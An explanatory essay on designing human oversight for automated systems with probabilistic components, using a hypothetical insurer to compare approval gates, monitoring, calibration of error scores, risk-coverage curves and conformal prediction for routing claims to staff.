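# When humans should be in the loop: designing oversight for systems with probabilistic components

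## Why errors in probabilistic systems raise no exception

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor its output and intervene where it would otherwise cause harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an organisation has to assign people to this work and train them for it, and that they need enough control over the system to act. Insurers, banks and public agencies have long run such oversight around ordinary software, which settles routine cases by itself and passes unusual ones to staff. Many now add a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories using patterns learned from past examples) or a language model (a program that generates text from learned patterns). Both are probabilistic components, meaning parts of a system whose output is a best guess that may be wrong even when the part works as built. The way ordinary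 software refers cases to staff relies on properties that probabilistic components lack.

### How ordinary software calls for a person

Ordinary software is mostly deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Its programmers specify in advance the conditions a case must meet. An insurance claim, for example, must carry a valid policy number, and the treatment must fall within the period of cover. The program checks these conditions one after another. If a check fails, the program stops normal processing and raises an exception, a signal that the case violates a condition. Control then passes to a handler, which is code written for that kind of failure. Sometimes the handler can fix the problem, for example by querying a second database when the first doesn't respond. If no handler can, the last one puts the case in a queue for a clerk, with a note of the failed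 condition. Passing a case from the automated path to a person is called escalation.

Goodenough's *Exception Handling* (1975) defined exception conditions and proposed programming language features for dealing with them in an orderly way. A stricter school of programming later held that a routine may respond to an exception only by trying again, usually by another method, or by putting its data back in order and reporting failure to whatever called it. The routine may not carry on as if nothing had happened, which matters for oversight because a case that needs a person then waits for one.

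The method scales very well. Private contractors process claims for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. They handled over 1.1 billion claims in the 2023 fiscal year, according to MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. That is about three million a day. Programmed checks called edits first look for missing entries and duplicates, then check whether Medicare covers the service. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reports in *Medicare Program Integrity* (2012) that the edits approve a claim, deny it or flag it for further review.

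Nobody could read three million claims a day, but deterministic rules make that unnecessary. A rule that treats one claim correctly will treat every identical claim correctly, so testers can examine it once, before release. The known failures are on a list that anyone can read, and when somebody discovers a new one, a programmer adds a condition for it. If the system raises no exception for a claim, its owner therefore knows that the claim has at least followed the rules.

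Passing a rule-based check is only limited evidence that a result is correct, because the rules can be wrong or incomplete. Even with automated claim checks in place, Medicare reported that 8.6% of its payments under the traditional programme in fiscal 2011, or $28.8 billion, were improper. Some improper payments lack adequate documentation, and a check that reads only the claim form cannot detect a gap in the patient's file. Deterministic programs can also report success when their output is wrong. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly mistaken queries to 15 public research databases. Eleven answered at least one such query with a success code and a wrong result. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count of all records, which in the worst case was 691 times too large.

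A rule can catch a database that filters incorrectly without raising an exception. The number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not must equal the total, and software can run the extra queries to check this. Dip and colleagues used this check on language models answering questions from a faulty test database. The models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs without the check and in 70.1% when a failed check only attached a warning to the number. When the surrounding software withheld the number, the figure fell to 1.7%, mostly because the models then answered that they could not determine the count. So nearly all of an exception's benefit comes from stopping the process rather than from its message. A person can also take over a question that the model leaves unanswered.

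### What a probabilistic component changes

Suppose a language model reads a hospital's letter and fills in the amount of a claim. The amount in the letter is $1,480, but the model writes $1,840. The program raises no exception, because the field contains a number under the limit and so meets every condition the programmers wrote. This is a silent error, a wrong output that violates no condition written in advance. Programmers can and should write rules for errors that a program can detect, such as an invoice whose items don't add up to its total. But a rule that caught every wrong amount would have to compare it with the right one, and if the program already had the right amount, the model would be unnecessary.

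*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) compared how often language models get the form of an answer right with how often they get its content right. It gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, which lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of each. The model with the best overall score, GPT-5.4, produced answers that fitted the schema about 99% of the time. About 80% of its individual values were right, and it got every value right in 47% of records. The exact rates will not carry over to a current system, because the scoring was harsh ("United States" counted as wrong where the answer key had "American"), the models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning, and stronger models have appeared since.

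Forcing a model's output into a valid format does little to make the content correct. Constrained decoding prevents a language model from producing anything outside a required format. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests in which it raised the share of validly formatted requests from one small model by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct requests by only 5.5 points. Two other families of models already produced valid requests every time, and the technique did not change how often those requests were correct.

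Failures in whole systems follow the same pattern. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 example systems in which several language models work together, and sorted the failures by type. Exceptions made up 6.4% of the failures and timeouts another 1.9%. Three quarters were answers that looked plausible but were unusable. These proportions are rough, because language models did the sorting and often disagreed about the type of a failure, but no plausible correction would make exceptions the usual case.

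A language model can even turn an exception raised elsewhere in the system into normal-looking output. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents a personal assistant program in which a logging bug stored an error page in place of the day's news items. A language model then turned the error text into a fluent report about a crisis at a software company, and the program delivered it as a routine digest. Wu collected 22 incidents from this one system in which all the automated checks passed, and people noticed roughly 70% of them by reading the output. Wu selected the incidents because they were silent, so they can't be used to estimate how common silent failures are. They do show that rule-based checks help mainly against failures that have already happened. In a review of 15 of the incidents, the system's existing checks had prevented none, while checks added afterwards would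 have blocked 87% from happening again.

Adding a new rule for each discovered fault works for bugs, because a bug has a cause that somebody can remove. A probabilistic component makes errors at some rate. If a model misreads 2% of letters, there is no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining or a better model may bring the rate down to 1%, but the owner will still not know which letters are misread.

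Removing randomness from a language model does not remove its errors. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes an experiment in which a model received the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it was set to always select the likeliest next word. The answers varied because the number of requests that a server processes together affects the order of its additions, and therefore the rounding. After the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical. This repeatability lets an investigator reproduce a disputed decision, but the model will also repeat any mistake it makes on the same input.

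Consistent results on one input are also weak evidence about the next input. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released over two years five times on each task, and also tested them with reworded instructions. Many models that could solve a task did not solve it on every run, and some performed differently when only the wording changed. Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. A tester of ordinary software can try one claim from each branch of the rules and trust the rest of the branch. With these models, a correct answer to one letter is weaker evidence that the model will correctly answer another letter that states the same facts differently.

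The error rate also changes with the inputs. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, the best score for correct values was 83.0% on encyclopedia passages, 67.2% on scanned documents and 23.7% on recorded meetings, although the models received all three as text. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, observed that machine learning systems tend to fail silently on unexpected inputs. If an insurer measures an error rate of 2% in spring and a large hospital chain redesigns its letters in summer, the rate may double without any warning from the software. A steady average can also hide a change in the outputs. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a production system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of measurement while the variety of its outputs shrank by a factor of 6.5.

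### How errors grow over a chain of steps

Many systems use a probabilistic component several times on one case, for example to read a letter, find the policy clause, compute the payment and write the reply. An exception at the first step would stop the case there, but a silent error passes to the second step as valid input.

If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that all t steps succeed is p^t. Twenty steps at 99% each give 0.99^20, or about 82%, so nearly one case in five contains an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that a chain can run for ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its success rate falls to a chosen level s. For a 50% chance of completing every step correctly, a component that is right 99% of the time can take about 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time can take about 693. Small improvements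 in per-step accuracy can therefore greatly increase the number of steps a system can take at the same overall success rate.

The formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that errors are independent, and that nothing corrects them. None of these assumptions holds exactly. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers from a list. The accuracy of single steps fell as the chain grew, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps, which makes it easier to decide where in the chain to put a reviewer.

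Independence matters less than it may seem. If twenty steps each go wrong in 1% of cases, the share of cases with at least one error can range from 1%, when the errors always fall on the same cases, to 20%, when they never overlap. The formula's 18% is close to the top of that range.

Correcting errors at each step matters most. A check that repairs nine out of ten errors raises the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9%, and that of a twenty-step chain from 82% to 98%. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a language model carried out a checksum calculation, recorded as 196 steps, in which every step had to be correct. The arithmetic became reliable once the model computed each basic operation several times and the most frequent answer was used. Long chains can therefore be reliable, but somebody has to build the checks into them, and repetition will not expose a mistake that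 the model makes every time.

### The insurer's 200 silent errors

A hypothetical insurer's system decides 10,000 claims a day. Under the old rules, 300 of these raised an exception and went to the claims staff. The insurer then installs a language model component that reads the documents and decides the claims. The old conditions still apply and raise the same 300 exceptions. But the component also decides 200 other claims wrongly, 2% of the day's total, and none of these raises an exception. Each uncaught error costs $400, and each review costs $5.

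The exception queue in the claims office is as long as before, and however carefully staff work through it, they will not find any of the 200 errors there. The queue provides only for the first of two tasks that Gaube and colleagues distinguish: handover, where a person takes over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence, and error detection, where a person has to recognise a bad output and decide whether to override it.

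To catch the 200, the insurer can use a human in the loop, who must contribute before an output takes effect, or a human on the loop, who can stop or change outputs that would otherwise take effect automatically. Either way, it needs a trigger, which is a rule or score that determines whether a case goes to a person. The score is often an estimated chance of error, and claims that score above a threshold go to staff. Such a score is only as useful as its calibration, which is how closely the estimated chances of error match how often the outputs are wrong.

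Review cost is the time, money and delay involved in having a person examine one case. The benefit to the insurer depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops or corrects. Reviewers can also change an output that was correct, which is called a wrongful override. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, lowers the catch rate. So does approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval. The insurer can measure the catch rate by planting seeded errors, which are known errors placed among the real cases. To find errors the trigger misses, it can draw an audit sample, a set of cases chosen at random for review regardless of the trigger.

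Under the old rules, the list of conditions determined most of these choices. Now the insurer has to decide which of the 9,700 claims that raise no exception a person should see, and whether that person should approve each one before payment or only have the power to stop it. It also has to decide how many reviews are worth $5 each, who should do them, and what information the reviewers should have. Finally, it needs a way to find out whether the reviewers are catching any errors.

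## Approving, monitoring, auditing and setting limits

The insurer has to decide what a person can do with a claim before it chooses which claims that person should see. A clerk could approve each payment before it goes out, monitor payments as they go out and stop a bad one, audit last week's payments for mistakes, or set the largest sum the system may pay by itself. People call all of these "human in the loop", but they give the clerk different powers and different information about the case. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, somebody who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in one of its steps.

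### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish being in the loop from being on the loop by the person's causal role. A person is in the loop if the process can't produce an effective output without them, and on the loop if the process runs without outside intervention but they can redirect it.

We can tell a gate from a switch by what happens when the person is absent. Claims pile up unpaid behind a gate, whereas a system with a switch pays them all, including the wrong ones. How carefully the person reviews payments doesn't affect the answer. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every payment without reading it is still a gate if the payment needs the click. A supervisor who studies every payment on a screen and lets them all through is a switch. Her attention changes none of those payments, but Baum and Laux still give it value because she would have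 stopped a faulty one.

The test also helps classify borderline cases. Suppose the insurer holds the day's payments for review each evening. Baum and Laux class a periodic review before outputs take effect as live monitoring with a delay. By their own definitions, this review is monitoring only if the payments go out even when nobody reviews them. If the reviewer has to release the payments before they can go out, the reviewer is a gate.

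### Live monitoring, later review and limits set in advance

A switch can act at three times. In live monitoring, which Baum and Laux call synchronous, the person can step in before an output takes effect. In later (asynchronous) review, the person reads logs every day or week and corrects the system's future behaviour, for example by changing a setting or having the model retrained. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, classifies its own periodic reviews as asynchronous. In anticipatory oversight, the person sets limits in advance on what the system may do.

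Only live monitoring can change a decision while it is being made. An auditor who finds in April that the system underpaid physiotherapy claims in March can improve the April payments, but somebody still has to reopen the March cases.

Every design choice restricts what a software system can do later. Baum and Laux identify three features that distinguish setting limits from ordinary design: the limits apply to a live process, they fit a particular context, and people can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. A $1,000 ceiling on automatic payments is oversight if the claims manager can lower it next week, but part of the design if nobody can change it.

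Their example of a self-driving vehicle shows that one person can hold several roles at once. The driver is a gate for lane changes, because the vehicle asks for confirmation before each one, and a switch for routing, because the vehicle picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to monitor live or correct. But if the driver can adjust the braking system's sensitivity or trigger distance, perhaps within a range fixed by law, the driver still oversees braking by setting limits in advance. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on the kind of decision, so the question has no single answer for a whole vehicle or a whole claims system.

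### From "acts if approved" to "acts unless vetoed"

An older approach ranks arrangements by how much the machine does alone. Sheridan and Verplank introduced a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control undersea vehicles remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens revised the scale in 2000 and applied it separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 4 it suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and acts without human input.

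Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6 of the scale, from a gate to a switch. The two screens might look almost identical, with an "approve" button on one and a "stop" button on the other. But every level up to 5 needs the person before anything happens, and every level from 6 on runs without them, so this is the only point on the scale where doing nothing changes from blocking an action to allowing it. Suppose the insurer makes 100 large payments a day and the reviewer gets to only 90 of them in time. At level 5 the other ten claimants wait, while at level 6 their payments go out unread.

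The scale still helps to describe how much work the machine takes over, and Baum and Laux offer their account as an addition to it. But an organisation that moves from level 5 to level 6 to save a little time also changes how its error rate is affected when staff are busy or absent.

### What gives a role real power

A clerk can hold either role on paper and still be unable to stop anything. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk and derive four conditions that an overseer must meet:

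- Causal power: the overseer has an action available that would make a relevant difference.
- Epistemic access: they know enough about the situation to see the risk and choose that action.
- Self-control: they can decide to act and then carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: they want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other interests.

Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as pressing a broken stop button or intervening in a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. An unattractive option still counts, so a worker who can halt a production line has power over it, however expensive the halt. Self-control can fail through no fault of the person. If watching a fleet of vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the job undermines the self-control it requires.

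On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An insurer would therefore be unfair to blame a clerk for a wrong payment if the clerk had no way to see the hospital's letter. The conditions rest on argument rather than experiment, and Sterz and colleagues say that researchers still have to test how particular working conditions affect them. They are most useful for finding faults in a plan. For example, requiring overseers to file a report after every override makes agreeing with the system the easier choice, even though the rule seems to promote accountability. Ranking clerks by the number of claims they close gives them a similar reason to agree.

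Epistemic access also depends on where the clerk's information comes from. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgment alongside a system from people who form it through the system. A judge who reads a computer's risk score is in the first group, because the judge can also study the case file. A surgeon who views tissue with a computer-generated overlay is in the second, because the surgeon could not form the same judgment without the overlay. If the model misreads $1,480 as $1,840 and the clerk sees only the model's summary, the clerk, like the surgeon, is judging through the system and has nothing to compare the number with. This is true whether the clerk is a gate or a switch.

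One person can rarely see everything that matters, so Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct single outputs, as when a radiologist changes a computer-written report on a patient. In the systemic layer, they look at many cases together and redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties. In one example, a hiring system scores recorded interviews. The hiring manager can hear the sound quality of one applicant's recording and ignore the score. A technician can see whether scores have shifted for a whole group of applicants and stop the scoring. A compliance officer judges whether the problems the other two report amount to unfair treatment.

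The insurer's layers of oversight matter when the hospital chain redesigns its letters. A clerk who corrects one odd amount has no reason to suspect the other letters. Someone who tracks error rates by hospital can see the rate jump, but only if clerks record their corrections and pass them on. Adding people without dividing the work can make oversight worse. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles in the hiring case, they found that two overseers with formal duties might each leave a problem to the other.

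### Choosing a role for each decision

The right role depends on how much time is available, whether somebody can reverse the decision, how bad a mistake would be, and how many such decisions there are.

Live monitoring can prevent harm only if, once an output is visible, a person has time to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm is done. How long the person needs depends heavily on what else they are doing. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the American aviation regulator, states that a user who is monitoring only one function will respond to a malfunction in it within one second, while a user busy with another task will take several seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 83 metres in three seconds. The standard advises designers to base the timing of early warnings on how long the user needs to adjust.

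A gate removes the race between T and R, because the process stops until the person answers. But the process needs a safe state to wait in, or asking for permission is itself dangerous. An insurance claim can sit in a queue overnight, but an aircraft in flight, as Gaube and colleagues note of air traffic control, "cannot be parked or paused". *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes a 2025 research seminar where the same issue came up. A working group considered a remote overseer of a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The vehicles made every time-critical decision themselves and called the overseer about matters such as the choice of route. The group also asked whether a vehicle always has a safe state to go into, and whether anyone can guarantee that it gets there.

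The case for requiring human approval before an action is stronger when the consequences are severe or irreversible. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends human review for high-stakes or irreversible actions and automatic handling of routine work within limits declared in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reserves prior approval for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. High volume is a reason against prior approval. If a review takes six minutes, the 9,700 claims that raise no exception would need 970 hours of reading a day, or about 121 full-time staff, and hurried reviewers tend to approve whatever they see.

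The choice between a gate and a switch matters most for cases that nobody reaches in time. A gate makes these cases wait, which causes whatever harm the delay does, while a switch lets them proceed at an average loss of p × L, where p is the chance that the output is wrong and L is the loss if it is. For a small payment with a 2% error rate and a $400 loss, the average loss is $8, so a switch is better if waiting would do more than $8 of harm. For a large payment with the same error rate and a $50,000 loss, the average is $1,000, so a gate is usually better, because few claimants would lose that much by waiting a day.

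Suppose the insurer's 9,700 claims lead to four kinds of decision:

| Decision | Number a day | Can it wait? | Can the insurer undo it? | Harm if wrong | Role for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | 9,000 | Yes, but many people would wait | Usually, by deducting it from a later payment | Low | Sets limits in advance, reviews later |
| Large payment | 100 | For a day or two | Often not, once the money has moved | High, for the insurer | Approves first |
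| Refusal | 590 | Yes, unless treatment depends on it | Formally, through an appeal | Can be high, for the patient | Approves first |
| Fraud report | 10 | Usually | No | High, for the accused | Approves first |

With these roles, people approve 700 decisions a day, which takes 70 hours, or about nine full-time staff.

Refusals are the hardest of the four to place. Patients can appeal, but reversing a wrong refusal then depends on the patient finding the insurer's mistake. Some will give up or postpone treatment, and the insurer will never learn that it was wrong. So the system may pay claims on its own, but a person should approve any refusal. If treatment is urgent, waiting for approval also does harm, so the approval step needs a deadline after which the claim goes to a senior clerk or the insurer pays. The law can also require a person to be involved in decisions like these, whatever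 the error rate.

A fraud report needs a person's approval before it goes to the police or another insurer, because a later retraction doesn't remove the suspicion. The approver needs to see the evidence itself and have the authority to drop the case.

### Undo, delay and staged release

A designer can change some of these properties, which can change the role a decision needs. For example, an undo option lengthens T. If the insurer can recover an overpayment within 90 days, a reviewer who needs a week can still correct it, even though the system paid in a second. Sterz and colleagues count reversing faulty decisions as oversight. Reversal does not clearly fit any of Baum and Laux's three timings, because their later review changes only future decisions, but it may be the most valuable kind of oversight for the claimant. It works only if it restores what the person lost and somebody discovers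 the error before the undo period ends.

Holding an output before it takes effect changes T in the same way. Sterz and colleagues observe that an overseer loses causal power if the option to override lasts only a split second. A two-day hold restores that power, but it does not let staff read more payments each day. With 9,000 small payments a day, 18,000 are waiting at any moment. The hold helps if useful information arrives during it, such as a corrected letter from the hospital or a warning from another check. It also delays every correct payment by two days, so it suits medium-sized payments better than small ones.

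Staged release limits the damage instead of adding time. If a new model decides all 9,000 small payments and gets 2% wrong, it makes 180 errors and costs the insurer $72,000 on its first day. If it decides 5% of them, it makes about nine errors and costs $3,600, and reviewers can read all 450 decisions in 45 hours. People can start as gates and become switches as results come in. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found that practitioners widely expect this path. One from the energy industry wanted people always in the loop at the start and then to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. In the study's defence surveillance case, national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions, so the role could not change however good the results were.

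Sometimes the designer can split a decision and require approval only for the part that can't be undone. When the system flags a claim as possible fraud, it can pause the payment and ask for more documents without approval, because a clerk can cancel both steps the next day. Sending the fraud report still needs approval. Similarly, the system can pay the undisputed part of a large claim at once and the rest after a clerk has read the file. Reviewers then have less to approve and more time to review it.

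### Does a mandatory sign-off count as oversight?

Baum and Laux distinguish approving a system's outputs from overseeing the process. They define an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor a process and intervene to reduce its risks substantially, and they place that role outside the process. A clerk who must approve every payment is part of the process. The same clerk may also oversee it, but that is a separate job. The two jobs can conflict because approving payments makes the clerk familiar with the system but may reduce their critical distance from it.

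Other writers use "oversight" more broadly. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) counts in-the-loop review as oversight and assigns on-the-loop supervision to low-risk systems, which is almost the reverse of Baum and Laux's view. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) includes validating outputs in its definition and traces the confusion to three separate histories. The person in the loop was a safeguard against accidents in aviation, an authoriser of attacks in the debate on autonomous weapons, and a source of training data in machine learning. At the seminar reported by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed approval among the forms of human involvement that serve the aims of oversight, but noted that the EU's AI Act uses a narrower concept. Gaube and colleagues, who include Baum and Laux, write in their air traffic example that each decision to accept or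 override a suggestion is an act of oversight.

Much of this is a disagreement about a word. A clerk who reads the file and uses their authority to reject bad payments reduces risk, so a definition that excludes this clerk is too narrow for practical use. But Baum and Laux are right that a required signature proves little beyond a person's presence, because a clerk who approves everything produces the same signatures as one who reads every file. They recommend an independent review of the overall pattern of decisions when the person approving is also the only plausible live overseer. For the insurer's 100 large payments, that means keeping the clerk's approval and having someone outside the claims team check what the clerk approves.

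## How a system can tell which outputs need a person

The insurer now sends 700 decisions a day to people because the stakes are high, and pays the other 9,000 claims automatically. About 180 of these small payments are wrong. Suppose staff have another 45 hours a day, enough to read 450 of the 9,000 claims. A random sample of 450 would contain about nine errors, so a trigger is worth having only if it finds many more than nine.

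Most triggers produce a score, whereas an exception gives only a yes or a no. The right threshold depends on how much a review costs, but no threshold will help if the score is unrelated to which outputs are wrong.

### Signals from the model

A classifier computes a probability for each possible category and picks the most probable one. If a claim gets 0.93 for physiotherapy, 0.04 for surgery and 0.03 for everything else, the estimated chance of error is 7%. These probabilities require no extra computation, because the classifier already uses them to pick its answer.

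A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This product is a poor guide to correctness because it shrinks as the answer gets longer and because different wordings of the same answer split the probability between them. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids the length problem by turning each decision into a multiple-choice question, so that the answer is a single letter with a single probability. But a model can still give a wrong answer a high probability. For example, a model that reads $1,480 as $1,840 may give the wrong digits a probability of 0.99.

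The system can also prompt a language model to give the percentage chance that its answer is right. This works even when the supplier doesn't release token probabilities. But the model generates the percentage as text, just as it does the answer, so whatever made the answer wrong can also make the percentage wrong.

Another signal is disagreement among repeated answers. The system runs the same case several times with some random variation, or through several models, and counts how often the answers match. If 14 of 20 runs give $1,480 and six give $1,840, the estimated chance that $1,480 is wrong is 30%. Ren and colleagues tested a version with 20 variations of the model's instructions. It performed well at some settings but took 20 times as much computation, and in some scenarios the model never chose the right option in 20 attempts. Using different models helps only if they make different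 mistakes, and all of them may misread a smudged digit.

### Signals from outside the model

A detector of unfamiliar inputs checks only the letter, not the output. It converts the letter into a list of numbers that describe its wording and layout, then measures how far these are from the numbers for letters in the model's training or test data. A large distance triggers a review. Of all the triggers, this one is the most likely to detect that the hospital chain has redesigned its letters. However, it will also flag a new letterhead that causes no errors, and it will miss a misread digit in a letter of the usual design. Harmless flags take up reviewers' time, and reviewers who see many false alarms tend to take later alarms less seriously.

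A check against outside facts compares the output with a record that the model didn't produce, such as the hospital's price list. If the list gives $1,480 for the treatment, the check catches the $1,840. If it gives a range of $1,200 to $1,900, both amounts pass. The check works regardless of the model's confidence, but only for the parts of an output that some record covers. If the record is outdated, the check will flag correct payments.

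Fixed rules can select outputs for review without estimating how likely each one is to be wrong. The insurer's rules send every refusal, fraud report and large payment to a person, and most of those 700 decisions are correct. The rules can still fail if they depend on a value that the model supplied. If the model reads $18,400 as $1,840, a large payment falls below the limit and nobody reviews it. Where possible, the rules should therefore use data that didn't pass through the model, such as the hospital's advance notice of an operation.

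### Calibration

A threshold of 5% means what it appears to mean only if about 5% of the outputs with that score are wrong. A score is well calibrated when this holds at every level: of the outputs with a stated confidence of 90%, 90% are right, and so on. To measure calibration, the insurer needs past cases with known answers. It sorts them into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here are invented figures for 1,000 poorly scanned letters, which are harder to read than the usual ones:

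| Stated confidence | Letters | Read correctly | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points |
| 85% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 10 points |
| 65% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of cases in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in group b and N is the total. For the table this gives 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 8.5 percentage points.

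Language models' stated confidence can be much further off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a leading model estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical problems and then try to resolve them. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine problems (10.3%). The ECE was 51.3 points, about the same as the difference between those two percentages. They can match only when the gaps all run in the same direction, so the model must have been overconfident at practically every confidence level. Open problems are an extreme test, and we shouldn't expect a gap that large when a model reads hospital letters.

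Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. The model in the mathematics study scored 0.351, whereas a forecaster who wrote "10%" next to every problem would have scored about 0.09. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than a baseline of calibrated guessing. An insurer that picks a model for its accuracy therefore can't assume its stated confidence will be usable.

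Poor calibration is fairly easy to correct. Using the table above, the insurer can treat a stated 95% as 90% and a stated 65% as 50%. The correction holds as long as new letters resemble the ones the insurer checked.

### Separating right outputs from wrong ones

A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for choosing which cases a person should review. Suppose a score assigns a 2% chance of error to each of the 9,000 small payments. Since 2% of them are wrong, the score's ECE is zero, but it gives no reason to read one payment before another.

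Suppose a second score assigns a 24% chance of error to 450 payments, 8% to another 450, 2% to 900 and 0.25% to the remaining 7,200, and that these figures are right too. The groups then contain 108, 36, 18 and 18 errors, again 180 in total. This score also has an ECE of zero, but staff who read the 450 riskiest payments will be shown 108 errors instead of nine.

A risk-coverage curve shows this difference. Coverage is the share of cases that the system accepts without review, and risk is the error rate among those cases. To draw the curve, the insurer ranks past cases by the system's confidence, from highest to lowest, and calculates the risk at each level of coverage.

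| Coverage | Payments sent to people | Errors among accepted payments | Risk with the second score | Risk with the constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,800 | 18 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 90% | 900 | 36 | 0.44% | 2% |
| 95% | 450 | 72 | 0.84% | 2% |
| 100% | 0 | 180 | 2% | 2% |

A flat curve means the score does not separate correct outputs from wrong ones. A curve that stays low and rises only near full coverage means most errors are among the few cases the score ranks last, so a person who reviews only those cases will see most of the errors.

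The mathematics study shows the opposite combination, poor calibration with some ability to separate. When one problem the model resolved was paired with one it didn't, the resolved problem had the higher stated probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. (The 71% is the AUROC, a common measure of how well a score ranks cases.) A correction table could bring the model's 61.7% down to a realistic level, but it would not improve the ranking, because it leaves the order of the cases unchanged. To rank cases better, the insurer needs a better signal, which may mean combining several signals or training a separate program to predict errors.

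### Conformal prediction

The insurer may want a guarantee about the error rate even if it doesn't trust the model's probabilities. Conformal prediction provides this by producing a set of answers instead of one, and the set contains the right answer at a rate the user chooses. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method requires no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data.

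Suppose the model assigns each claim to a type of treatment, and the insurer wants the right type to be in the set for 95% of claims.

1. The insurer collects 99 past claims whose correct type it knows and which played no part in training the model.
2. For each claim, it takes the probability that the model gave to the correct type and subtracts it from 1. The result is high when the model gave the truth little weight.
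3. It sorts the 99 results from lowest to highest and finds the one at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where N is the number of claims, ε is the permitted rate of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.95, so it takes the 95th. Suppose the 95th result is 0.88.
4. For each new claim, it keeps every type to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.88, or 0.12.
5. If exactly one type remains, the system proceeds. Otherwise the claim goes to a person.

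If a claim scores 0.93 for physiotherapy and 0.04 for surgery, only physiotherapy remains as a possible type, and the claim goes through without a clerk. If it scores 0.70 for physiotherapy and 0.20 for surgery, both types remain, so a clerk has to choose.

The method works because, if the new claim comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to land at any of the 100 possible ranks. It therefore has a 95% chance of landing among the lowest 95, and whenever it does, the right type is in the set. This holds however good or bad the model is. A bad model gives the right types low probabilities, which lowers the cut-off, so more types stay in each set and more claims go to a person.

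The 95% guarantee applies only to the average over all claims. If the set contains the right type for 98% of ordinary claims but only 68% of claims from one difficult hospital, and that hospital sends a tenth of the claims, the average is still 95%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the same rate for every particular input without assumptions about how the data are distributed. The insurer can get a guarantee for each hospital by calibrating each one separately, but a 95% target requires at least 19 checked claims per hospital. With fewer, the formula in step 3 gives a rank beyond the end of the list.

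The average also includes the claims that people handle. Suppose 60% of claims leave several possible types and go to a clerk, while 40% go through automatically. If all the misses fall among the automatic claims, 5 in every 40 of those are wrong, or 12.5%. An insurer that takes 95% as the accuracy of its automatic decisions could therefore be badly mistaken.

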